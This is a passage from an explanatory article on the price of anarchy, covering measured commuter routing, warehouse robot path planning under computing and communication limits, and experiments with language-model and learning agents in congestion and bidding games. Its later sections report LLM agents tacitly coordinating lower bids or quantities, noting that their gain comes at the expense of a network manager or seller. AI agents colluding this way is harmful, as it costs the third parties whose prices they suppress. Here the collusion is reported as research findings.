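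The students took 1.11 times as long as Google's weekday estimates and 1.22 times as long as estimates that used Sunday traffic for the cars. Monnot and colleagues presented these figures as lower and upper limits on the price of anarchy. But the lower figure is how much slower students were than the best route in that day's traffic, so it doesn't really measure the price of anarchy. If every student had found that route, the figure would be 1, no matter how much time a planner could have saved by rerouting everybody.

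A revision later that year, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), keeps only an upper limit. It divides the recorded times by the times on empty roads. No plan can make a trip faster than it would be on empty roads, so the price of anarchy can't exceed this ratio. The limit was 1.34, based on benchmarks that were more optimistic than before and also left out waiting at bus stops and stations. The journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), calls the measure the free-flow index and presents it as the first upper bound on the price of anarchy that uses traffic measurements without a model.

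The figure of 1.34 combines car trips with bus and metro trips, and 57% of the students used public transport. The limit is 1.18 for public transport alone and 1.86 for cars. The relevant figure for drivers is 1.86, which is not much below the theoretical limit of 2.15.

This limit is probably very loose. The same calculation for the five cities that Çolak and colleagues studied gives limits from 1.26 in Porto to 1.68 in Rio de Janeiro, but the price of anarchy in their models is at most 1.08. The Singapore data therefore rule out an extreme loss among drivers but are consistent with almost no loss.

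Monnot and colleagues also measured how well individual students chose. They grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of one another, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same type of transport. A student's regret is how much longer his or her trip took than the fastest in the group. Among students who weren't the fastest in their group, the median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, a fifth of the average 29-minute trip. About one student in twenty lost more than 22 minutes, although Monnot and colleagues describe the regret as low.

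In an exact equilibrium, comparable students would all have about the same travel time. Some of the difference between their times is noise in the sensors, and some students may have preferred a cheaper or cooler route, or one they could share with friends. But among students who always used the same type of transport, 94% kept to the same route, and such habits can leave drivers worse off than in the equilibrium the theory assumes. A good navigation app could recover that part of the loss without sending anyone on a slower route for the benefit of others.

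Singapore is also an unusual city. The government limits car ownership with a licence that often costs more than the car, and few schools are in the centre, where many adults work. Singapore came 19th in a 2024 ranking of 25 Southeast Asian cities by congestion (reported in Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2025).

### Why the loss fades in light and heavy traffic

A network's price of anarchy changes with the amount of traffic. Suppose the travel time on Pigou's narrow road is proportional to the number of drivers using it and is an hour when there are 1,000, while the wide road always takes an hour.

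| Drivers | Total hours, selfish | Total hours, optimum | Hours wasted | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 750 | 563 | 500 | 63 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 250 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 250 | 1.03 |

With 500 drivers or fewer, the planner also puts everybody on the narrow road. With more than 1,000, the extra drivers take the wide road under either system, so the waste stays at 250 hours but becomes a smaller share of the growing total travel time.

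On any network with linear travel times, each road takes ax + b to drive, where ax is the delay from traffic and b is the time on an empty road. A selfish driver compares routes by adding up ax + b over their roads, while a planner adds up 2ax + b. In light traffic, ax is tiny and both choose by b. In heavy traffic, b hardly matters, and Roughgarden and Tardos showed that selfish routing is optimal when b is zero. The driver and the planner disagree most when ax is about as large as b, and Youn and colleagues found that the price of anarchy peaked roughly there in their simulations of artificial networks.

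In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on every network whose travel times are polynomials without negative coefficients. The proof allows any number of origins and destinations, as long as each pair's share of the total traffic stays fixed. If every road's travel time has the form ax⁴ + b, where x is the traffic on that road, a result they cite by Wu and colleagues implies that the excess over 1 eventually shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth power of total traffic. Once traffic is heavy enough, doubling it cuts the excess to about a sixteenth or less.

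They also calculated the ratio for Sioux Falls in South Dakota, a standard test case in transport research, with trips between 528 pairs of places. It was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rose, and later fell back towards 1. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, it was 1.005. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in the models of Boston, London and New York, where the ratio rises and falls several times before returning towards 1.

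The rule has exceptions. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues constructed three parallel roads with travel times of

$$x^d\left[1+\tfrac12\sin(\log x)\right],\qquad x^d,\qquad x^d\left[1+\tfrac12\cos(\log x)\right]$$

For d of 2 or more, all three curves rise smoothly, but the steepness of the outer two keeps oscillating, however light or heavy the traffic. The price of anarchy therefore keeps moving up and down between two values above 1. Real roads are unlikely to behave this way. The assumption of fixed shares is more likely to fail in practice. If Pigou's road keeps its 1,000 drivers and all the growth takes place on a separate road that takes no time, the price of anarchy stays at 4/3 however heavy the city's total traffic becomes.

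It is also unclear whether rush hour counts as heavy traffic in the theorem's sense. In Sioux Falls, the median traffic was already past the level where the ratio peaked. In Boston, the ratio peaked at 10,000 vehicles an hour, which Youn and colleagues call quite realistic. The heavy-traffic result also needs travel-time curves that allow any amount of traffic on a road, even far above its capacity, so it doesn't cover the server queues described earlier, where the delay becomes infinite as requests approach the server's limit. The light-traffic result does cover them, so an operator whose servers are mostly idle has little to gain from routing requests centrally.

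Traffic can be terrible even when the ratio is near 1. In August 2010, trucks heading for Beijing caused a jam 100 kilometres long on China's G110 road, and some drivers spent five days in it. If every route is hopelessly full, even the best plan leads to terrible delays, so selfish routing may be only slightly worse by comparison. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that selfish routing is not the real cause of delay in very heavy traffic, and that tolls or rerouting aimed at the optimum would bring little improvement.

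### Drivers who refuse long detours

The worst cases in the theory need drivers who consider absurdly slow routes. When Pigou's roads are empty, the narrow one takes no time and the wide one takes an hour, so the ratio of their travel times is infinite. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) compare this to a commuter who considers getting to work by going around the globe. They calculated how bad selfish routing can get if drivers consider only routes that take at most a certain multiple of the fastest route's time when roads are empty.

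Suppose traffic doubles the narrow road's travel time, from half an hour when empty to an hour when everybody uses it. The wide road still takes an hour. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road and need an hour each. A planner who moves half of them to the wide road cuts the others' trip to 45 minutes, for an average of 52.5 minutes. The ratio of the selfish average to the planned one falls from 4/3 to 8/7, because half an hour of every trip is driving time that no plan can remove. The ratio is no higher on any set of parallel roads with linear travel times where traffic at most doubles a road's empty travel time.

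| Longest route drivers consider, on empty roads | Linear, separate routes | Linear, any network | ax⁴ + b, separate routes | ax⁴ + b, any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the fastest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times the fastest | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| 2 times the fastest | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Overlapping routes allow larger losses than routes that share no junctions, but only when there is a limit on detours. A city can therefore reduce the possible loss through its road layout.

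Benita and colleagues compared the routes of Singapore commuters with a map of the road network and found that close to 80% stayed within twice the fastest time. This makes 1.70 a more realistic bound than 2.15, but it isn't guaranteed, because the theorem holds only if every driver stays within twice the fastest time, and about a fifth of the commuters didn't. Drivers might also accept longer detours if congestion got worse. The model also restricts the planner to routes that drivers would consider, so a planner who could force people onto longer routes might save more than the bounds in the table.

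### What the estimates hold fixed

None of these studies measured how much time drivers saved by taking the optimal routes. They calculated the optimum instead, except for the Singapore study, which used an empty road in its place. A model with too few side streets gives the planner too few alternative routes, and both Youn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out most minor roads. A congestion curve that is too steep exaggerates the delay caused by crowding.

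The models also hold departure times fixed, treating the peak as a period of steady traffic in which drivers choose only a route. Real drivers can also leave earlier or later, and a planner who spread departures over the morning might save time that rerouting alone could not. An operator of AI agents can often spread out work in this way, because many computing jobs can be delayed an hour more easily than a commute can.

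The number of trips is also fixed, although faster roads may attract more drivers and cancel part of the time saved. Monnot and colleagues criticise the price of anarchy for this reason, since it compares only ways of routing a given number of cars. Çolak and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a carefully chosen 1% of trips could cut travel times by 18%, compared with 5 to 8% from rerouting an entire city in their own study.

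## Whether central planning makes robot teams work better

Unlike cities, many warehouses have a central planner, a single program that routes all the traffic and often directs hundreds of robots. The robots usually have one owner and one goal, so they get in each other's way because of poor coordination or missing information, not selfishness. Researchers can simulate the same floor under different planners and count the finished tasks. Good central planners do best in most of these comparisons if they can compute a plan in time and their messages arrive. Both conditions get harder to meet as teams grow.

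### Why the best plan is out of reach

Researchers call the problem multi-agent path finding. In the standard version, the floor is a grid and each robot has a starting cell and a goal. At every time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at once, and neighbouring robots may not swap cells. The planner looks for paths that minimise either the robots' total travel time or the time at which the last one arrives. In a working warehouse, a robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, so the planner instead maximises throughput, the number of goals the robots reach in a given time.

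One robot has at most five options at each step: moving in one of four directions or waiting. Ten robots together have almost 10 million combinations of moves, and 100 robots have about 10^70. Planning each robot's path separately avoids searching these combinations, but the paths can then collide.

Some methods can avoid checking most of the combinations, but no known method finds the best plan quickly in every large case. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for four common measures of time and distance, even on maps where paths cross only at junctions. Geft and Halperin (2022), in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, showed that minimising total distance is still NP-hard on a two-dimensional grid, the usual model of a warehouse, even if the robots move one at a time and never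 stop on the way. Even when any robot can take any goal, minimising the robots' summed costs is NP-hard if they have to stay at the goals they reach, according to *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026).

A large robot fleet therefore often cannot achieve the social optimum that the price of anarchy is measured against, although these proofs concern only exact optima in the worst case.

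### How warehouse planners simplify the problem

Conflict-based search plans a path for each robot alone and then looks for collisions. If robots A and B would both enter the same cell at step 7, it makes two versions of the plan, one that bars A from the cell at that step and one that bars B. It then continues with the version that takes the least total time. This eventually finds an optimal plan, but the number of versions can grow exponentially.

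Prioritised planning gives up the optimum for speed. The planner puts the robots in order, finds a path for the first as if it were alone, then finds a path for each later robot, treating the earlier ones as moving obstacles. It computes only one path per robot, but a bad order can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose robot A's goal is at the entrance to a dead-end aisle and robot B's goal is at the far end. If the planner starts with A and A gets there first, A parks in the entrance and B can't get in. If the planner starts with B, A waits for B to pass and both reach their goals. With 100 robots, there are far too many orders to try them all.

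Planners also reduce computation by planning only a short way ahead. In rolling-horizon planning, the planner finds collision-free paths for the next w steps, lets the robots carry out the first h, and then plans again with their new goals. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) normally uses w = 20 and h = 5.

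Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) plans only one step ahead and settles conflicts locally. Each robot tries to move to the neighbouring cell nearest its goal. If another robot is in the way, that robot temporarily inherits the first one's priority and has to move. If it can't move, the first robot tries a different cell. Zheng and colleagues describe PIBT as decentralised and fast enough for thousands of robots, but prone to congestion because it doesn't plan further ahead.

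Liang, Thomason and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring Progress for Multiple Mobile Robots*, adapt the idea of inherited priority to robots with different owners. Each robot plans for itself but must follow one-way rules around obstacles. To enter a contested space, it files a request, and older requests have priority. A robot with an older request can make others move out of its way, and they can make further robots move. An arbiter coordinates only the robots that have to move. Liang and colleagues proved that every robot can reach any goal in finite time if all of them follow the rules and the floor isn't too full. The owners keep their independence but may lose some efficiency, because the proof doesn't guarantee short routes.

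### Central and local planners on the same floor

Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods in simulation on two maps. One resembles an Amazon warehouse, with obstacles on 15% of the floor. The other resembles a warehouse built by the automation company Symbotic, with narrow passages and obstacles on 57% of the floor. Every planner had one second of processor time per planning step. If a central planner ran out of time, a repair program made robots wait wherever they would otherwise have collided. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot finished in 800 time steps.

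| Planner | How it decides | Amazon map, 80 robots | Amazon map, 120 robots | Symbotic map, 80 robots | Symbotic map, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based search | Centrally, aiming for the optimum | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Priority-based search | Centrally, searching for good priorities | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| PIBT | Locally, one step at a time | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
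| WPPL | Starts from PIBT's plan, then improves it centrally | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Learned priorities | Centrally, with a neural network choosing the order | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |

Conflict-based search, the only one of these planners that aims for an optimal plan, did worst everywhere because it couldn't finish in time. Priority-based search was the best planner on the Symbotic map with 80 robots, where it used only three quarters of the one second it was allowed. With 120 robots it ran out of time, and the fleet's output fell from 1,670 tasks to about 210. On the Amazon map with 120 robots, the simple local rule finished nearly five times as many tasks as priority-based search.

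The best central planner beat the local rule in every case. With 120 robots, it finished 59% more tasks on the Amazon map and over four times as many on the Symbotic map, where robots that don't look ahead can easily get stuck in narrow passages. When each planner had the number of robots and the planning horizon that suited it best, the central planner still led by 3,364 tasks to 1,939 on the Amazon map and 1,740 to 477 on the Symbotic map.

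Zheng and colleagues designed the winning planner, and two of them work for Symbotic. However, WPPL, other researchers' winning entry in a 2023 robot-routing competition, also beat PIBT in every case. WPPL starts from the local rule's plan and uses the remaining time to improve it centrally, so it has a usable plan even if time runs out.

The robots in these simulations turn instantly and never need to brake. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) tested planners with vehicles that take time to turn, speed up and slow down, and that must not run into the vehicle in front. With many vehicles, prioritised planning and a method that repairs faulty plans had trouble finding any solution. Methods based on PIBT handled large fleets better, though their plans were less efficient. These results suggest central planning loses some of its advantage when the vehicles are realistic,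 but they don't directly contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, because each vehicle had only one trip to make.

In a small warehouse, which robot gets which order can matter more than how the robots find their paths. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) simulated nine vehicles among 32 shelves and compared conflict-based search with DHC, a decentralised planner that learns from experience.

| Who gets which order | Throughput with central path planning | Throughput with decentralised path planning |
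|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Scheduled | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Scheduling the orders raised throughput by 64% with the central path planner and 57% with the decentralised one. Switching from decentralised to central path planning raised it by only 5% to 9%. The decentralised planner needed about 15 times as much computing time as the central one, so decentralising a decision doesn't always reduce the computing time. With only nine vehicles, there was little congestion for a central path planner to prevent. An owner of a small fleet should probably centralise order scheduling before path planning.

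### Congestion that better planning doesn't remove

Adding robots to a floor eventually slows the work, sometimes suddenly. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated a clothing warehouse in which thousands of small robots hang from rails. Each robot takes the shortest route, and when two need the same piece of rail, the one with lower priority waits. Throughput rose steadily until about 10,000 robots were entering per hour. Above that rate, most runs either worked almost perfectly or jammed and delivered almost nothing, even with the same settings.

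An average over many runs would hide this split. A warehouse could work well for a long time and then jam even if nobody changed anything. Kuckling and colleagues warn that owners who tune a fleet for the highest throughput may be bringing it closer to jamming. The robots in this simulation didn't plan around one another, so a good central planner might raise the limit. But the collapse of priority-based search with 120 robots suggests that central planners have limits too. A coordinator could prevent some jams just by restricting how many robots are on the floor, without planning their paths.

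A warehouse owner can also improve coordination by changing the layout, which, like tolls on roads, doesn't require controlling every move. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, found that common layouts get congested with many robots even under the best planners of the time. These layouts have neat rows of shelves to help human workers find things, which robots don't need. A search program tried irregular layouts with the same number of shelves. The best ones reduced congestion, and in some cases the warehouse could use twice as many robots. Yu drew a similar conclusion from the hardness proof and recommended structures such as highways and raised crossings, so that fewer robots meet head-on.

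### What Amazon's DeepFleet shows

Amazon has the largest fleet. Its announcement of DeepFleet, a set of AI models for its warehouse robots, reports one million robots in more than 300 buildings. The technical paper, *DEEPFLEET* (2025), describes four models trained on millions of hours of robot traffic to predict how the robots will move. The models differ mainly in how much of the floor each prediction is based on.

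| Model | Information behind each prediction | Size (parameters) | Error in position | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's recent moves, the 30 nearest robots, and the 100 nearest locations and objects | 97 million | 8.7 metres | 3% |
| Robot-floor | One robot's recent moves and a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 metres | 10% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image, with one pixel per location | 900 million | 25.0 metres | 187% |
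| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a network of linked locations | 13 million | 10.8 metres | 14% |

Amazon's researchers tested the models on a week of traffic from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of the training data. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds. The position error is the average distance between a robot's predicted and real paths, after correcting for differences in timing. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way.

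The robot-centric model was the most accurate on both measures, although the robot-floor model better predicted when robots would load and unload. The tiny graph-floor model, which passes information between neighbouring locations, was the second most accurate at predicting position. The researchers concluded that using information about the whole floor for every robot's prediction is an inefficient use of a model's capacity. The models are hard to compare fairly because they differ greatly in size and had between 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours of training data.

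The paper tests how well models can predict a centrally directed fleet. A coordinator gives the robots their tasks, and the models receive each robot's goal as an input. Local information is enough to predict the fleet fairly well, and nearby traffic seems to determine most of what a robot does in the next minute. This isn't evidence for decentralised control, because the paper doesn't test how the fleet would perform without the coordinator.

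Amazon announced that DeepFleet would cut its robot fleet's travel time by 10%. It later wrote that the models already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, and that this has made the fleet 10% more efficient. But the same article ends by describing congestion forecasts as the first use and assigning tasks as a longer-term goal. Amazon doesn't explain how it measured the 10% or what it compared DeepFleet with. If the figure is right, it measures what better forecasts add to a fleet that already had a central coordinator, not the benefit of having a central coordinator.

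The article also confirms that computing time is a constraint. Amazon knows exactly which programs its robots run, so in principle it could simulate the next few minutes instead of training a model to predict them. But simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all available time to improve its plans.

### When messages get lost

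All these comparisons assume that the planner knows where the robots are and that they receive its instructions. Guo, Karlovitz and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when messages fail, in *The Price of Anarchy: Centralized versus Distributed Resource Allocation Trade-offs*. Their agents are unselfish and all bid to maximise the team's total revenue, so the loss isn't strictly a price of anarchy, despite the title.

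Guo and colleagues simulated 60 agents, such as mobile sensors, that had to carry out 130 tasks. Thirty tasks were there at the start, and the other 100 arrived one at a time, every 50 milliseconds on average. Each task took a second and could require several abilities, so it sometimes needed more than one agent. They divided the agents into between one and ten groups by location. In each group, one agent acted as auctioneer, announcing tasks, collecting bids and assigning the work to whichever agents added the most revenue after costs. With one group, a single auctioneer assigned tasks for the whole team.

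Communication quality had six levels, from very poor (level 1) to perfect (level 6). A message was more likely to fail if it had to travel further or if the sender was close to a jammer, a device that blocks radio signals. Agents kept resending a message until it got through or expired. Guo and colleagues ran each combination of settings at least 100 times.

With perfect or fairly good communication, one centre completed the most tasks, and results got worse with every further division. A formula that Guo and colleagues use for a simpler case helps to explain why. Suppose that any agent can do any task and that a task is lost if everyone is busy when it arrives. With m agents and enough work to keep a agents busy on average, the share of tasks lost is

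$$\frac{a^m/m!}{\sum_{i=0}^{m} a^i/i!}$$

With 20 agents and enough work for 20, a single group loses 16% of its tasks. Four groups of five, each with a quarter of the work, lose 28%, and ten pairs lose 40%. Smaller groups lose more because some are overloaded while others are idle, as happens with servers that don't pool their capacity.

When communication got worse, several groups did better than one. Messages within a small group travel a shorter distance, so more of them arrive. But too many groups made the results worse again. At level 2, the best number was three groups on a grid 100 units wide and seven on a grid 200 units wide, where messages had further to go. The number of agents didn't change the best number of groups, because it didn't affect how many messages got through.

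Jammers had surprisingly little effect on the best number of groups. It was four without jammers, when about 80% of attempts to communicate succeeded, and five with five jammers, when fewer than 1% did. More groups would have shortened the distances further, but each would have had fewer of the abilities the tasks required. With almost all their messages blocked, the agents still supplied just over 30% of those abilities.

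A central coordinator can also estimate the bids of agents it can't reach. Guo and colleagues gave each auctioneer a stand-in for every agent in its group, which could bid when the real agent was out of contact. The auctioneer multiplied the value of each bid by the estimated chance that the agent would receive the assignment. For example, a bid of 10 from a drone with a 50% chance of getting the message would count as 5, and would lose to a bid of 6 from a drone with a 90% chance, which would count as 5.4. A stand-in stopped bidding once its agent had been silent for about two seconds. The stand-ins improved results by 10 to 20%.

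These results support matching the number of centres to the quality of communication. They don't show how agents would perform without a centre, because even the smallest groups had an auctioneer.

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (September 2026), Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos use a similar structure for robots that have to avoid collisions. They divide 20 to 100 simulated robots into four groups, each with a coordinator that always has its own robots' positions. The groups exchange messages, of which 20%, 40% or 60% are lost. When a message is missing, a neural network estimates its contents from earlier ones. Each coordinator uses the messages and its own robots' positions and goals to pick one of a fixed set of signals, which have no preset meaning. It then uses the signal, the positions and the goals, but not the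 messages themselves, to propose a move for each robot.

Before the robots move, a safety program checks every position that robots in neighbouring groups could reach in the next step. If the proposed moves could cause a collision, it looks for a safe alternative that changes the moves of at most two robots. If it finds none within 500 attempts, the whole group waits.

In tests with 40 to 100 robots and 20% of messages lost, there were no collisions, and the safety program changed between 3.5% and 7.9% of the robots' moves. The program can't guarantee that robots will avoid collisions when messages fail, because it then relies on estimated positions. Grouping the robots also reduces communication. If each of 100 robots reports to all the others, they send 9,900 reports per step, while four groups exchange at most 300.

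Sun and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first was fully decentralised learning, in which each robot chooses its own moves and communicates with all the others. With 60 robots and 20% of messages lost, these robots earned a much lower reward in training than the grouped robots. The second was IC3Net, an earlier method in which agents learn to communicate. With 40 and 60 robots, a larger share of robots reached their goals when grouped than when using IC3Net, at all three rates of message loss.

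The experiment shows that some centralisation helps, but not whether four coordinators are better than one, because neither of the two alternatives is a central planner. It also assumes that messages within a group never fail, whereas message failures made large groups do badly in Guo and colleagues' simulations. The robots work without an overall coordinator, but they need one in training, where a program with information about every group judges how well the whole team is doing.

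## Whether AI agents behave like the selfish players in the theorems

The upper limits on the price of anarchy hold for agents that have reached an equilibrium or that learn without regret. AI agents sometimes meet one of these conditions, but in experiments, changes to their instructions, what they know about past rounds or how fast they learn have made them do much better or much worse than the equilibrium. When they do better by cooperating, people outside the group may be worse off as a result.

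### Bidding for a share of a network link

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In the first, agents bid for capacity on a network link. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of all the bids. An earlier theorem guarantees that the equilibrium achieves at least 3/4 of the best possible value. The worst case has one large agent, to which the whole link is worth 1, and many small agents, to which it is worth half as much. The total value would be highest, at 1, if the large agent got the whole link. But a higher bid raises the price of all the capacity it buys, so it stops when it has half the link, and the total value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

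The second game is a form of Cournot competition. Each agent chooses how many units of a resource to take, and the price per unit equals the total number taken. Suppose two agents each value a unit at 15. In equilibrium, each takes 5 units at a price of 10 and gains 25. If each took only 3.75, the price would be 7.5 and each would gain about 28.

The instructions largely determined how the agents played. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total gain over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves. When agents were also told how everyone could gain from cooperating, they came close to the best joint result. In one run of the quantity game, one agent cut its quantity from 5 to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were taking 3.75.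 When the experimenters made one agent take more, the other retaliated, but it returned to 3.75 once its opponent cut back. Cooperation broke down as the last round approached, when little future cooperation was left to protect.

In the bidding game, the agents learned from the hint that they would get the same shares for less money if they all lowered their bids. The hint also included a strategy: signal with a low bid, match low bids from others, and punish anyone who took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that language-model agents can carry out a cooperative strategy without talking to each other, but not that they would come up with one themselves.

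The bidding result also has little to do with the loss that the 3/4 guarantee limits. Both agents valued the link at 2, so its capacity was worth 2 in total however they divided it, and the equilibrium wasted nothing. If both lowered their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each could raise its own gain from 0.5 to 0.9, but the extra 0.4 each would come from the network's manager. In the quantity game, the agents' gain is a real saving if the price stands for something like congestion. If a seller receives the price, the seller loses more than the agents gain.

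With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on what they could see. When they saw only the total of everyone's choices, they played erratically and stayed away from the best joint result, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own gain. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness. A simpler explanation is that an agent can't match or punish others if it doesn't know who did what. Either way, this is a problem for large systems, because agents sharing a busy road or server can usually see how many others are using it but not who they are. Agents also switched suddenly from cooperation to selfish play when one valued the resource much more than the other.

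### What agents know about past rounds

In the route-choice experiment by Goodyear and colleagues, 18 copies of GPT-4o could use a link that made everyone's trip slower. The experiment tested eight ways of describing past rounds to the agents. Each description covered either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, reported either the agent's payoff or its regret (how much better it could have done on another route), and came as either a full transcript or a summary. The table gives the average number of agents that used the harmful link, which would be all 18 in equilibrium.

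| What the agent learned about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices, own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices, own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The human subjects averaged 14.8, so the agents behaved most like people when they got a summary of their own choices and payoffs. Two standard learning algorithms averaged between 13.8 and 13.9. With regret summaries, the agents were closer to the equilibrium than either the people or the algorithms, so the theory's limits should describe such agents fairly well.

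The low figure of 4.7 does not show that the agents cooperated. In a version of the game without the harmful link, the two routes were identical and the best outcome was nine agents on each, but agents with full transcripts crowded together, leaving only about 15% of the group on the emptier route. A 15–3 split has an average cost of 340, compared with 300 for an even split. When agents received summaries, about 40% took the emptier route, which lowers the average cost to about 304. From reading the agents' reasoning, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that those with full transcripts often reacted only to the latest round.

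Language-model travellers can reach a stable outcome in a game of this kind. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites a two-route experiment in which they reached equal travel times over 20 simulated days. The paper adds that agents that rely on prompts alone have trouble reaching a stable outcome, especially where the equilibrium requires them to choose at random.

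### Learning that never settles

Simple learning algorithms can crowd together in the same way, and here mathematicians can say exactly when it happens. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied two roads whose travel times are proportional to their traffic. Selfish routing is optimal on such roads, so the price of anarchy is 1. Every agent uses multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that makes an agent less likely to choose a road after a slow trip on it. If x is the share of agents on the first road and b is its share in equilibrium, the share in the next round is

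$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

The number a is proportional to the number of agents and also rises with how sharply each agent reacts to a slow trip. The equilibrium is stable only when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for two identical roads. The table shows how the share on the first of two identical roads changes, starting from a 60–40 split.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
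|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 60% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 20 | 60% | 17% | 99% | 1% | 99% |

With a = 20, nearly everybody eventually switches roads together in every round, so each road is fast only when it is empty, and the average trip takes almost twice as long as in the optimum. An operator could cause this by adding agents, since doubling their number raises a from 5 to 10, past the limit of 8. If the roads differ, adding enough agents makes the pattern chaotic, and each road's share of the traffic becomes practically impossible to predict. The problem is easy to miss because each road's traffic still averages exactly its equilibrium share over time.

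The guarantee that no-regret learners' average travel time stays within the price-of-anarchy bound doesn't cover these drivers. They use multiplicative weights, a standard example of no-regret learning, but the rule removes regret only if agents react less and less sharply over time, and here they keep reacting at the same strength. A driver who had stayed on one road throughout would have found it full in half the rounds and nearly empty in the rest, and would have spent about half as much time travelling as the others. The drivers who keep switching therefore have a large regret that never shrinks.

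If agents do react less sharply over time, the guarantee holds, but it may take too long to be useful. With k roads to choose from, the average regret after T rounds is at most about

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}$$

where M is the worst delay possible in a single round. For two roads, it takes about 7,000 rounds to bring this limit down to 1% of M, or 19 years of daily commuting. Even 1% of M can be a lot. If a whole city drove on one road, the jam could last hundreds of hours, and 1% of that is several hours per trip. Software agents that choose a server many times a second could get through 7,000 rounds in minutes, so this matters less for them. But new agents may keep joining. Chotibut and colleagues show that if agents react less sharply in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, a population that grows at the same rate can keep the system chaotic forever.

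They also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related rule did not settle and did worse than simple greedy choices. An owner of many agents can avoid this problem by making each agent react less strongly as the number of agents grows. The owner has to make one central decision about their design but doesn't have to direct their individual choices.

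### Cycles that beat the equilibrium

On other networks, agents that keep changing routes do better than agents in equilibrium. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulated 100 agents on Braess's network with the harmful link open. The agents used Q-learning, in which each agent updates its estimate of how good a route is after each trip. The average trip time repeatedly dropped towards the optimum of 1.5 hours, then slowly rose back towards the equilibrium of 2 hours.

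These cycles occur because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken, so its other estimates become outdated. After slow trips drive most agents off the link, the link is fast, but an agent finds out only by trying it. In the simulations, agents picked a random route in 1% of rounds, so each one tested the link about once in 300 rounds. They drifted back gradually, and trips got slower until another wave of agents left. When agents updated their estimates for all routes at the same rate, including those they hadn't taken, the cycles disappeared and the agents settled at the equilibrium. Better information made the group worse off, as it did for the language-model agents that learned their regret.

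Whether constant switching helps depends on how good the equilibrium is. On the roads that Chotibut and colleagues studied, the equilibrium is the optimum, so any departure from it adds travel time. In Braess's network, everybody takes the harmful link at equilibrium, so trips get faster when drivers temporarily leave it.

The agents did best when each new trip moved their estimate 60% to 80% of the way to the latest result. But independent owners would not choose these settings. If everybody else's agents learn at a rate of 60%, an owner gets faster trips by setting its own agent to about 1%, which smooths out the noise the others create. If everybody else's agents learn very slowly, an owner does better with fast learning. Carissimo and colleagues found no single learning rate that all owners would stick to. Owners also gain by using any information about other routes, and doing so weakens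 the cycles. A company that ran all the agents could keep the benefit by giving them the same settings, but owners who each choose for themselves would probably lose most of it.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

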